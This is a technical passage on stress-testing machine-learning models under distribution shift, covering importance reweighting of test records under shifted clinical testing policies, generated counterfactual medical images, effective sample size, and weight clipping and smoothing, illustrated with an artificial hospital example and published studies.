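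The method can also estimate how much a repair would help by comparing simulations with and without the fault. In a twelve-week illustration with five faults, a failed join affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, an error in currency units was the most valuable fault to fix, though without population weights, fixing it seemed slightly harmful. The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled, because the available features did not capture whatever caused it.

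The experimental conditions favoured the method, because Leest and colleagues injected the faults themselves and, in the main comparisons, specified which ones were present. When four faults occurred together and only some were specified, the method's errors were larger, but they shrank with each additional fault specified. They did not test the effect of specifying the wrong fault. The same division between reweighting records and changing feature values applies to a hypothetical environment, except that the tester chooses the fault rate and the population instead of reading them from logs.

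### Editing images to imitate another scanner

Weighting can't turn a set of X-rays from one manufacturer's scanner into X-rays from another's, because the other scanner's images have probability zero in the source. A tester can edit the images instead, but has to know how the other scanner affects every pixel. Without that knowledge, testers often just change brightness, contrast or sharpness, which is easy but may not produce images like those from any scanner in use.

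Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, learn the mechanism from data by training a generative model on images labelled with the scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. Given an image, the model infers hidden variables that represent everything the labels don't cover, such as anatomy. It then changes the scanner type and generates a new image from the same hidden variables. For a chest X-ray, the new image should show the same chest as it would have appeared on another scanner.

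They compared classifiers' scores on these images with their scores on real images from the other scanner or sex, selected to have the same mix of labels and, for chest X-rays, ages. The chest X-ray classifiers detected pneumonia, and the mammography classifiers graded breast density. They used three architectures and trained each with three random seeds. The table shows the correlation between the simulated and real changes in performance, and Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none).

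| Change | Correlation, generated images | Kendall's τ, generated images | Correlation, best simple edit | Kendall's τ, best simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Chest X-ray, recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 | at most 0.36 |
| Chest X-ray, both | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mammography, scanner | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower | lower |

The generated images were clearly better than simple edits, but the correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because half of the 18 classifiers faced a scanner that lowered performance and the other half faced one that raised it. A method that predicts both directions correctly will have a high correlation even if it ranks the classifiers within each group poorly, and the τ of 0.49 suggests that the ranking was only moderately accurate. In mammography, the generated images gave the right direction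 in 96% of cases but understated the losses. For one of the three scanners, the average error in the predicted change was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from altering the image's gamma (its mid-tones).

The generator's training data also included images from the target scanner, although without diagnoses. The method therefore reduces the need for labelled images from the target scanner but still requires unlabelled ones, so it can't simulate a scanner that nobody has images from. Edits to recorded sex are harder to interpret, because they may also change anything else in the images that was correlated with sex, such as differences in how staff took them.

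### A scale between reweighting and editing

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, put both operations into one formula. They ask how small a change to the data would be enough to raise a model's average loss to a chosen level r. A model that fails only after a large change is stable. Each record starts with features and label ẑ and weight 1. It may move to new values z and take a new weight w, at a cost of

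θ₁ · w · d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ · φ(w).

Here d is the squared distance between the old and new features, and is infinite if the label changes. The function φ is zero at w = 1 and grows as w moves away from 1; one choice is φ(w) = w log w − w + 1. The stability score is the lowest average cost at which the weighted loss reaches r while the weights average 1.

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ set the penalties for changing a record's feature values and for reweighting it, respectively. If θ₁ is infinite, only reweighting is possible, and if θ₂ is infinite, only changes to feature values are. To compare settings in between, Blanchet and colleagues hold 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

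In the solution, each record moves to the z that maximises h · ℓ(z) − θ₁ · d(z, ẑ), which is the loss at z, scaled by a number h, minus a penalty for the move. With the φ above, the record's new weight is proportional to the exponential of that maximum divided by θ₂. h is just large enough for the average loss to reach r. When the loss is 0 or 1, a correctly classified record moves to the nearest point that the model misclassifies if the squared distance to it is less than h/θ₁, and otherwise stays where it is.

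In a toy problem with 200 points in two groups, reweighting alone put most of the weight on a few points near the boundary between the groups, while editing alone moved many points a long way. When both were allowed with equal penalties, the changes were moderate and more evenly spread. On census data from California, small neural networks trained on deliberately distorted records were the most stable when the penalty for editing was low, and networks trained to emphasise high-loss records were the most stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. The ranking of two models by a single stability score can therefore depend on the penalties, which the data don't determine.

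The criterion also doesn't account for policies or causal mechanisms. For an untested healthy patient in the artificial hospital, the smallest edit that causes an error is to add a test order and leave the result at 0, which produces the same impossible record as before. The criterion is better suited to finding features that a model is sensitive to than to simulating a particular change. When Blanchet and colleagues allowed only one feature at a time to move, models that predicted income were sensitive to the feature "American Indian". In a follow-up check, one network's accuracy was 72% for the racial group on which it performed worst, compared with 82% overall.

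### Synthetic test data

A tester can also replace the original records with generated ones. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the held-out data, choose a new distribution for a few variables such as age, and have the model generate the other variables to match. They do this because weighting gives noisy estimates when the result depends on a few heavily weighted records. A generative model can use patterns from the whole dataset to fill in regions with few records.

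Van Breugel and colleagues tested synthetic data on models trained on US cancer records and used on British ones. When the generator was given some of the British patients' characteristics, the synthetic data estimated the models' accuracy with an average error of 0.023. The average error was 0.258 for the ordinary US test score and 0.180 for real US records resampled to match the same characteristics, although resampling was more accurate for one of the seven models. But a generator adds no new observations. Where the data are thin, it replaces sampling noise with built-in assumptions about how features and labels are related. It also requires the tester to model nearly the whole distribution, which weighting was designed to avoid. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when there are only a few records to learn from.

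### Choosing a method

The choice depends on which process in the world has changed and on what the tester knows about it.

| Change to simulate | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors order tests by a different rule | Reweight | The old policy, and overlap |
| Doctors only cancel tests | Blank the results, or reweight | For blanking, that the tests did not affect the patients |
| Some patients get more tests, others fewer | Blank results, then weight to correct for unavailable tests | The old policy, a weaker form of overlap, and tests that did not affect the patients |
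| The mix of patients or users changes | Reweight | Enough records of every kind that becomes common |
| Values go missing, or a pipeline fails | Edit the values and rerun the model | The fault's rate and effect, and access to the model |
| The population changes and a pipeline fails | Edit the faulty features and weight on the others | Logs that identify the fault |
| Record-keeping improves | Collect the missing values or model them | Information that the held-out data lack |
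| A new scanner replaces the old one | Generate edited images | Unlabelled images from the new scanner |
| The new environment depends on very few held-out records | Generate synthetic records, with caution | A good model of nearly the whole distribution |
| No particular change; the aim is to find fragile features | The optimal-transport criterion | Prices for editing and reweighting |

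## Choosing plausible new policies and generating many environments

A tester usually has only a rough idea of how doctors will order tests next year, so one set of weights is not enough. Budgets may tighten, for example, or new staff may be worse at recognising sick patients. It makes sense to write the new policy as the old policy plus a change with a few adjustable numbers. Each setting of those numbers gives an environment, and adding another takes almost no extra computation because the estimate of the old policy stays the same.

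### Shift functions

Thams and colleagues make the change on the log-odds scale. Let η(Z) be the log-odds that doctors order a test in circumstances Z. Under the new policy, the log-odds are

η(Z) + s(Z; δ).

Here s is the shift function, a formula that the tester chooses, and δ stands for its parameters. Setting δ to 0 must give s = 0, so the source distribution is always one of the environments. The main forms are:

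- A constant change, s = δ, which raises or lowers the log-odds equally for all patients.
- A group-specific change, such as s = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y, which uses one number for healthy patients and another for sick ones.
- A multiplicative change, s = δ · η(Z), which turns the log-odds into (1 + δ) · η(Z) and so stretches or shrinks the differences between patients.

In the artificial hospital, the old log-odds are −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick ones. A multiplicative change with δ = −1 makes both 0, so every patient has a 50% chance of being tested. This is the coin toss that raised the classifier's error to 44.0%. With δ = 1, the log-odds become −2 and +2, so doctors test 12% of healthy patients and 88% of sick ones, and the error falls from 25.2% to 13.0%. The overall testing rate stays at 50% only because this hospital is symmetric. If doctors tested 1% of some patients and 10% of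 others, δ = −1 would raise both rates to 50%. A tester who mainly wants to change how well doctors distinguish sick patients from healthy ones can instead scale each patient's distance from the average log-odds, which changes the overall rate much less.

Adding δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^δ. Kennedy proposed this change in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017) for studying medical treatments, as an alternative to asking what would happen if doctors treated everyone. If the odds rise by half, someone with a 1% chance of treatment now has about a 1.5% chance, which is easier to imagine than forcing the treatment on them.

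Multiplying the odds by the same number changes different probabilities by different amounts. Doubling the odds raises 50% to 67% and 25% to 40%, but 1% only to 2%. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) mentions multiplying the probability itself instead, which is easier to explain but can give impossible values, since twice 60% is 120%. Thams and colleagues see the uneven effect as an advantage. Adding 10 percentage points to a probability of 60% is a moderate change, but adding them to 0.01% makes the event a thousand times as common. Multiplying the odds by enough to raise 60% to 70% raises 0.01% to only about 0.016%.

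### The weight for a yes-or-no decision

Under the old policy, the probability of a test is exp(η) / (1 + exp(η)) and the probability of no test is 1 / (1 + exp(η)). The new policy has the same form with η + s in place of η. Dividing new by old gives one formula for both cases, where W is 1 for a tested patient and 0 for an untested one:

w = exp(s · W) · (1 + exp(η)) / (1 + exp(η + s)).

For a tested sick patient in the artificial hospital, η = 1, and a constant change of 1 gives 2.718 × 3.718 / 8.389 = 1.205, as before.

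A tested patient's weight is exp(s) times that of an untested patient in the same circumstances. The weight w always lies between exp(−|s|) and exp(|s|), however rare the decision was, so a constant change of 1 never produces a weight above 2.72. But a policy of testing everyone would give a weight of 100 to a tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested.

This kind of change also cannot violate the overlap condition. Patients whom doctors never test have log-odds of minus infinity, so adding a finite number keeps their probability of being tested at zero. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) presents this as a practical advantage, because an analyst can't know in advance whether such patients exist. But it also means that no finite δ can show what would happen if the hospital began testing these patients.

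The old policy can have any form, because any rule for a yes-or-no decision assigns log-odds to each patient and the shift function only adds to them. The tester can estimate these log-odds, η, with a large neural network or a table of past frequencies. If doctors test far more people over 65 because of a screening programme, the new policy keeps that jump at 65. The tester therefore has to justify only the one or two parameters of the shift rather than a whole new policy, although a bad estimate of η still gives bad weights.

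### Counts, measurements and several policies at once

The same method works for any conditional distribution of the form

P(W | Z) = g(W) · exp(η(Z) · T(W) − h(η(Z))),

which statisticians call an exponential family. T(W) is a numerical summary of W, g(W) is a factor that doesn't depend on Z, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, T(W) = W and h(η) = log(1 + exp(η)). Replacing η with η + s gives the weight

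w = exp(s · T(W) + h(η) − h(η + s)).

If W is the number of blood tests per day and follows a Poisson distribution, a constant δ multiplies its mean by e^δ. A choice among several kinds of scan works like a yes-or-no decision, but with a parameter for each option. Any policy over a finite list of options has the required form, but the tester has to assume that form for counts and measurements, because the old policy may not be Poisson or normal.

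For measurements, the size of a plausible shift also depends on the variance. Thams and colleagues compare two normal distributions with variances of 1 and 0.001. Raising the mean by 1 is plausible for the first, but it moves the second by more than 30 standard deviations. Adding δ to the parameter that multiplies W moves the mean by δ times the variance, so when δ is 1, the second mean moves by only 0.001. Adding δ to the parameter that controls the variance can make the variance negative. Multiplying that parameter by 1 + δ, with δ above −1, avoids this.

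For drug doses, *Incremental effects for continuous exposures* (2024) recommends an exponential tilt, which makes the larger of the doses already in use more common without creating new ones. The more obvious change, adding the same amount to every dose, may produce doses that no patient in the data received.

When several policies change together, the tester gives each its own shift function and multiplies the resulting weights. In a 2022 experiment with a classifier that labelled computer-generated faces as male or female, Thams and colleagues changed the distributions of eight attributes, such as baldness and glasses. They used 31 parameters, one for every combination of values of each attribute's causes, so the family of shifts includes every possible set of conditional probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) allows even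 more flexibility by letting the multiplier of the odds vary with all of a person's recorded features. This flexibility helps a researcher design a policy, but a tester has to say which of the resulting environments are plausible.

### Bounds on the change and on the resulting rates

Many clinicians know how often their hospital orders a test, but few could judge whether a shift of −1.05 in log-odds is plausible. Thams and colleagues prove that, for a constant change δ in log-odds, the overall testing rate strictly increases with δ. Each achievable rate therefore corresponds to exactly one δ, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval. This lets a tester specify a fall from 20% to 15% and compute the weights. Known limits on the testing rate can be converted into limits on δ in the same way. For example, if the laboratory in the artificial hospital can handle tests for at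 most 60% of patients, δ cannot exceed about 0.5.

Thams and colleagues show how much the bounds matter by imagining a conversation with clinicians about the artificial hospital. At each step, they search for the environment within the bounds where accuracy is lowest. A later section explains this search.

| Permitted changes | Lowest accuracy | Policy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Any change for healthy and sick patients | 16% | Doctors test all of the healthy and none of the sick |
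| Any overall change, but the extra change for sick patients is at most 1 in either direction | 50% | Doctors test nobody |
| The same change for everyone, lowering the overall rate by at most 20 percentage points | 69% | Doctors test 30% of patients |

The accuracy in the source is 75%, so the clinicians' objections alone shrink the reported loss from 59 percentage points to 6, with the same classifier and data. A tester should therefore report the bounds and the testing rates in each group beside the score, so that readers can object too. Bounds can also be too tight. Thams and colleagues warn that the result will be falsely reassuring if the permitted changes leave out an important real one. The third row, for example, does not allow doctors to become worse at recognising sick patients.

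### Ranges from differences already seen

Differences between hospitals, years or individual doctors give less subjective bounds. Suppose that among feverish patients of the same age and history, the source hospital tests 20% and two others test 15% and 30%. The other two differ from the source by −0.35 and +0.54 in log-odds, which is a reasonable first range for δ. The comparison must use similar patients, because otherwise a hospital with sicker patients will seem to have a different testing policy.

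Some training methods use the same idea. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes two, anchor regression and DRIG, which protect a linear model against shifts up to some multiple γ of the variation seen between environments. The data determine the directions and typical size of the shifts, but someone has to choose γ. Setting γ to 1 means assuming the future will vary about as much as the past.

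Observed differences between two datasets can mislead because part of any difference is random fluctuation that will not recur. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) models the ratio between two populations as a systematic part multiplied by random noise, and warns that a flexible estimator will partly fit the noise. A range based on the largest and smallest differences observed across many small clinics will therefore be too wide. It is safer to estimate a few broad differences, such as one per age group, and to discount those based on few patients.

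The other problem is that the observed sites may never have differed in the way that matters. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) deals with this by adding two terms, one for directions in which the training environments differed and one for directions in which they did not. In the paper's linear setting, the training data determine the most robust model only if future shifts stay within directions already seen. If all the hospitals in a dataset follow the same national guideline on lactate testing, comparing them does not show what would happen if the guideline changed.

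### Grids, random draws and written scenarios

With one or two parameters, the tester can evaluate the model on a grid of values. For one parameter, this gives a response curve. Here is the curve for constant changes in the artificial hospital.

| Change in log-odds | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Overall testing rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 15.8% | 39.1% |
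| −1 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| 0 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| +0.5 | 37.8% | 81.8% | 59.8% | 24.9% |
| +1 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 69.0% | 26.2% |
| +2 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 84.2% | 30.8% |

A little more testing helps slightly, and cuts do more harm than increases of the same size. Thams and colleagues found the same pattern with a loss that scores the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted labels. A response curve can be drawn without deciding which δ is likely. Hospital managers can find their expected testing rate on the curve and see how quickly the error grows on either side.

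In a related example that included patients' ages, Thams and colleagues used a two-dimensional grid, with separate changes from −5 to 5 for healthy and sick patients. Grids soon become impractical as parameters are added. With eleven values per parameter, two parameters make 121 environments, but the 31 parameters in the face experiment would make more than 10³².

Random draws work with any number of parameters. The tester states a distribution over δ, draws a few hundred or thousand values, and reports the spread of the model's scores. Thams and colleagues drew 400 random shifts of equal overall size in the face experiment. A deliberate search then found a shift of the same size with lower accuracy than any of the 400, so random draws can miss the worst cases when there are many parameters. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) drew 5,000 altered test sets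 for each setting and reported the highest calibration error and the lowest AUROC among them. It edited feature values instead of reweighting records, but the same sampling approach applies to both. The worst result depends partly on the number of draws, so a stated percentile is easier to compare between studies. The paper also tested seven kinds of shift that the model was not designed to handle, which is a useful check on the chosen distribution.

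The share of draws in which a model fails depends on the distribution the tester chose, so it is not the probability that the model will fail. Suppose an error above 30% is unacceptable in the artificial hospital, and the tester draws constant changes from a normal distribution with mean 0. The error is unacceptable in 4% of draws if the standard deviation is 0.5 and in 22% if it is 1, although the hospital and the classifier are the same. To treat either figure as the probability of failure, the tester would need evidence for the distribution, such as estimates of δ from many hospitals and a reason to think that the next hospital resembles a random one of them.

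Random environments can also be used to train models, as *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) did for tabular data. It sampled synthetic records with unequal probabilities that depended on the label, the features or both, and combined up to four environments in one training table.

A written scenario describes one change in words, and the tester translates it directly into a new policy. If the artificial hospital tested everyone on admission, the classifier's error would be 37.9%. If a strike closed the laboratory, the error would be 50%. No finite δ gives either policy exactly, although large values come close. People who run a hospital can recognise a scenario, argue about it and prepare for it. But a list of scenarios contains only what somebody thought of, so it works best alongside a response curve or random draws.

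### Reversing an association without changing the totals

Some shift functions change both the association between two variables and the overall frequency of one of them. For example, if a hospital starts using one scanner more for sick patients, that scanner's share of all scans also rises. The *PhysioTRACE* stress tests avoid this because the totals stay the same when the association is removed or reversed.

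For example, suppose that half of the held-out recordings are abnormal, and that device A made 80% of the abnormal recordings and 20% of the normal ones. To remove the association between device and label, the tester gives a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 to abnormal recordings from A and normal ones from the other device, and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 to the rest. To reverse the association, so that A accounts for 20% of the abnormal recordings and 80% of the normal ones, the tester uses weights of 0.25 and 4 instead. Device A still accounts for half of the recordings after either reweighting. All four combinations of device and label must occur in the held-out data.

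The clearest test of the method used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp relative to a reference. Analysts can recompute a recording with a different reference, which changes the waveform but not the underlying brain activity. *PhysioTRACE* used three references for every recording and trained two simple classifiers on the output of the same neural network. In the first classifier's training data, one reference was associated with abnormal recordings. The second classifier was a control, trained on data without this association. The table gives their AUROCs on 185 held-out recordings for one version of the network.

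| Association between reference and diagnosis | Classifier trained with the association | Control |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.828 | 0.768 |
| Absent | 0.722 | 0.768 |
| Reversed | 0.599 | 0.768 |

Across ten versions of the network, from two training methods, the first classifier lost about 0.2 more AUROC than the control when the association was reversed. The control's score stayed steady, so the first classifier's drop did not occur simply because the reversed environment gives more weight to difficult recordings. Individual predictions also suggest that the classifier relied on the association. It gave one normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal with the reference it had learned to associate with disease, and 14% and 19% with the other two references.

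The EEG association was planted deliberately, but *PhysioTRACE* also examined a natural one, between device and diagnosis, in 8,888 electrocardiograms (heart recordings) from two devices at one site. Of the recordings from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other. *PhysioTRACE* measured the strength of this association in the training data and tested classifiers with it at full strength, half strength, zero, half reversed and fully reversed. These settings multiply the observed association by different factors, with its observed strength as the natural limit. When the association was reversed, classifiers built on two different networks lost 0.023 and 0.060 more AUROC than their controls. For another pair of devices, which had almost no association with diagnosis, the extra loss was practically zero.

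These smaller losses don't show that the classifiers responded to the hardware, because the devices also differed in their patients and years of use. Reversing the association with a device also reverses the associations with everything correlated with that device. A classifier that used only age, sex and recording year had an extra loss of 0.061, as large as either of the others. A full reversal also isn't a forecast, since it may not hold at any hospital. The half-strength environments are more useful for judging the effect of a realistic change.

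### Reweighting through the model's own predictions

Yang and colleagues generate environments by weighting records using only the model's predictions, without choosing a policy. One environment might contain more of the records with high predictions, for example. They study models that predict a number, and measure error as the squared difference between prediction and label.

Some weighting of this kind will change the overall error if and only if the average squared error varies across predicted values. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but Yang and colleagues prove that checking a simple set of them is enough. For each threshold, the tester keeps only the records with predictions at or below it and compares their average error with the average over all records. The test statistic is the average of the squared differences over the thresholds, and a large value is evidence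 that the error is not invariant.

The aim is to detect models that rely on consequences of the label. Suppose the label equals a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of that function's value. A model that has learned exactly this function has the same expected squared error at every predicted value, but a model that also uses a consequence of the label often does not. In one simulation, ordinary least squares used both a cause and a consequence, with a mean squared error of 2.86 on data like the training data. When Yang and colleagues changed how the consequence arose, the error rose to between 8.9 and 13.9. A model trained with a large penalty on the test statistic had an error of about 4.0 in every case. The penalty helped less with a neural network and a nonlinear relation. It reduced the error under all three changes, but no setting brought the error down to that of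 the true causal function under all three.

Passing the test does not show that a model is causal. When the features and the label are jointly normal, ordinary least squares passes even if it uses a feature that the label causes. The test is also unsuitable for yes-or-no labels, because when a well-calibrated classifier predicts a probability p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which varies with p. Since the weights depend only on the features, the environments contain only covariate shift and cannot represent a change in who gets a blood test.

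## Sampling error and how far a policy can be moved

A tester can specify any new policy, but the held-out data may contain few records of the kind that policy would make common. Suppose doctors tested 10 of 1,000 similar patients, and the tester wants to know the model's error if the doctors had tested half. Each tested patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and each untested patient a weight of 0.5 / 0.99 = 0.505. The ten tested patients count for as much as the other 990, so one more mistake by the model on a tested patient raises the estimated error by five percentage points. For a policy of testing everyone, the estimate would depend only on those ten patients.

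### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It equals n when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single record has all the weight. In the example above, it is 40 for the policy of testing half the patients and 10 for the policy of testing everyone.

The weights average 1 over the source distribution P, so n_eff is about n / E_P[w²]. The denominator equals 1 + χ², where χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²] is both the variance of the weights and the chi-squared divergence between the new and old distributions, which is 0 if the two are identical. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, gives the same identity in terms of the Rényi divergence of order 2.

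When the log-odds of a test rise by 1 in the artificial hospital, E_P[w²] is the sum of each group's share times its squared weight:

0.1345 × 1.859² + 0.3655 × 0.684² + 0.3655 × 1.205² + 0.1345 × 0.443² = 1.193.

With 1,000 patients, the effective sample size is therefore 1,000 / 1.193 = 838. The table also includes the coin toss and a more extreme policy that swaps the two testing rates, so that doctors test 73% of healthy patients and 27% of sick ones.

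| Environment | Error | Effective sample size | Standard error implied by it | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 25.2% | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Log-odds + 1 | 26.2% | 838 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Half of each group tested | 44.0% | 786 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Testing rates swapped | 62.7% | 479 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The last two columns differ because the effective sample size does not depend on the losses. The standard error of a weighted error rate ℓ̄ is √(Σ wᵢ²(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)²) / Σ wᵢ, which also depends on whether the heavily weighted records have unusual losses. A tester should report an interval based on this formula and use the effective sample size as a warning sign. The effective sample size should be calculated from only the records a metric uses. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the model detects, uses only the 500 sick patients, whose effective sample size is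 240 after the swap.

At this hospital, no testing policy can reduce the expected effective sample size below 269, because even the less common decision in each group happens 27% of the time.

### Several policies at once

When several policies change, their weights multiply. Suppose the hospital has several kinds of test, and doctors order each at the original rates, independently of the others given illness. If the same change applies to every test, the overall E_P[w²] is the value for one test raised to the power of the number of tests. The one-test value is 1.272 for the coin toss and 2.086 for the swap, so 1,000 patients give the following effective sample sizes.

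| Number of policies changed | Half of each group tested | Testing rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 479 |
| 2 | 619 | 230 |
| 5 | 301 | 25 |
| 10 | 91 | less than 1 |

An actual sample cannot have an effective size below 1, so the last entry means that 1,000 patients are far too few for the calculation to work. Small changes reduce the effective sample size much less, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in log-odds. Raising the log-odds of all ten tests by 0.3 leaves an effective sample size of 839, about the same as raising the log-odds of a single test by 1.

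### How many records a distant policy needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, reweighting needs roughly exp(D) records, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w under the new distribution. A typical record from the new distribution has a weight near exp(D), so it is about exp(D) times as common there as in the source. A source sample much smaller than exp(D) will probably contain no such records.

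In more detail, if n = exp(D + t) and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average absolute error of the estimate is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log w > D + t/2),

with the probability taken under the new distribution. If n is well below exp(D), even the average weight is likely to fall short of 1. The bound is too loose for planning a study, since making its first term 0.1 already takes 10,000 times exp(D) records. It is more useful for showing how fast the requirement grows.

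One of their examples amounts to changing 100 independent yes-or-no decisions per record from a probability of 50% to 70%. In this example, exp(D) is about 3,700 and 1 + χ² is about 2.8 million. The random variation in log w makes the first figure uncertain by a factor of about 50 in either direction, but a calculation based on variance still gives a far larger sample size. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to squaring the weights, which lets a few rare, enormous ones dominate the average, whereas taking logarithms reduces their influence. exp(D) is never larger than 1 + χ², and the gap between them has no upper limit.

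In the same example, the standard deviation estimated from the sample was misleadingly small because most samples lacked the records with large weights. An effective sample size computed from observed weights can be misleading in the same way. With a yes-or-no policy, the tester can avoid much of this problem by computing each patient's expected squared weight, Σ Q(W | Z)² / P(W | Z), summed over both possible decisions, including the one the doctor did not make.

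Estimating the rate of a rare error takes even more data. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, for estimating a rare event's probability to within a small percentage of its value, the relevant D is between the source and the new distribution restricted to that event. If a model fails on one record in 1,000, the threshold is 1,000 records even when no policy changes.

Cortes and colleagues give a bound that holds at any sample size if no weight exceeds M. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − α, the model's true error in the new environment is at most the weighted estimate plus

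2M log(1/α) / 3n + √(2(1 + χ²) log(1/α) / n).

For the swapped policy with 1,000 patients and α = 0.05, this adds 11.7 percentage points. An ordinary one-sided interval adds about 3, but relies on the estimate being approximately normal. Cortes and colleagues also prove that if the models under consideration include one that is always wrong, the error is at least √(χ² / 4n) with some fixed probability, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on χ².

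#### Shifting a measurement

Weights for a measurement such as age or blood pressure can have no ceiling. Thams and colleagues work out a simple case in which X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the new distribution has mean δ. The weight is exp(δX − δ²/2), and if the loss is X itself, the variance of the estimate is

[exp(δ²)(1 + 4δ²) − δ²] / n,

which grows like δ² exp(δ²). The effective sample size is about n · exp(−δ²). With 1,000 records, this leaves 368 for a shift of one standard deviation, 18 for two, and less than 1 for three. In their simulated hospital, weighting remained accurate when the log-odds of testing changed, but became very noisy when the average age did.

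Reweighting is also unreliable when the new distribution is much wider than the source. Cortes and colleagues show that, for normal distributions, the weights have infinite variance unless the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the new distribution's. Reweighting data from a hospital with a narrow range of patient ages is therefore not a safe way to simulate one with a much wider range, even if the average age is the same.

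### Normalising and clipping

The simplest remedy, already part of the procedure, is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This self-normalised estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points for the swapped policy, compared with 3.6 for the plain average of w · ℓ, but it has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Normalising can also hide gaps in the data, because it makes the weights sum to 1 even if part of the new distribution is missing. Bottou and colleagues warn that it gives wrong answers in that case, so the tester should check the average weight before dividing.

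Bottou and colleagues instead discard every record whose weight reaches a limit R, and state how much this could have changed the answer. Let Ŷ be the average of w · ℓ over all n records, with the discarded weights set to 0, and let Ŵ be the average of the same weights. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the true value lies between

Ŷ − ε and Ŷ + M(1 − Ŵ + ξ) + ε.

Here ε and ξ allow for sampling error in Ŷ and Ŵ, and they shrink as n grows. The term M(1 − Ŵ) covers the discarded part of the new distribution, where the loss could be anything from 0 to M.

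In the example with ten tested patients, suppose the tester discards all ten and the model errs on 10% of the others. Ŷ is then 5% and Ŵ is 0.5, so the error lies between 5% and 55%, plus or minus a few points of sampling error. The interval is wide because the tester has discarded all the data about half of the new distribution. Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the part of the interval due to sampling error. When the part due to clipping is wide, Bottou and colleagues recommend changing how the data are collected, for instance by randomising the policy over a wider range. In their Bing data, the part due to clipping grew sharply once the simulated thresholds left the range that the engineers had explored.

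They usually set R to the fifth-largest weight in the data, although the theory requires choosing it beforehand. A common alternative is to lower large weights to R instead of discarding the records. Both kinds of clipping reduce visible noise but add bias, which stays hidden without an interval for what was removed. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, capping weights at their 99th percentile made the estimates less variable but moved the typical estimate further from the truth.

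### Smoothing the largest weights

Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with less erratic ones instead of cutting them all to the same value. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) take the largest n/5 or 3√n weights, whichever is fewer (95 for 1,000 records). They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of upper tails, to them and replace the weights in order of size with values from the fitted curve. No smoothed weight may exceed the largest original one.

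The fit also gives a diagnostic, k̂, which estimates how heavy the tail is. The weights have a finite variance if the true k is below 0.5. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, smoothed estimates were still useful for k̂ up to about 0.7, but above that they converged too slowly and their error estimates were unreliable. Smoothing adds some bias, which grows with k. The method is best suited to policies that depend on many features or to shifts in measurements. The artificial hospital has only four different weights, so there is no tail to fit.

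### Weighting on coarser groups

The tester can sometimes give similar records the same weight without biasing the estimate. Bottou and colleagues simulated changes that affected advertisement scores, but users see only the advertisements, and many different scores produce the same page. To estimate clicks, they could therefore weight each page by the new probability of showing its advertisements divided by the old probability. These weights varied less than weights based on the scores and gave accurate estimates over a wider range of thresholds.

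Mandoline, an evaluation method from 2021, weights records by coarse slices that its users define. Replacing the weights in a slice with their average never increases the variance of the weights, but it biases the estimate by the average covariance between weight and loss within slices, so the choice of slices is critical. If a tester slices the artificial hospital's patients only by illness, the average weight is 1 in both slices under every testing policy. The effective sample size is then the full 1,000, but the estimated error after the swap is 25.2% instead of 62.7%.

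Cortes and colleagues grouped the weights by size into quantiles, averaged them within each quantile, and chose the number of quantiles by cross-validation. In a small experiment on training a classifier, this converged faster than using the original weights, while capping the largest 1% of weights made the results worse.

### Predicting the loss first

The doubly robust estimate, which combines weighting with a model m(Z, W) of the loss, is

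(1/n) Σᵢ [Σ_W Q(W | Zᵢ) · m(Zᵢ, W)] + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · [ℓᵢ − m(Zᵢ, Wᵢ)].

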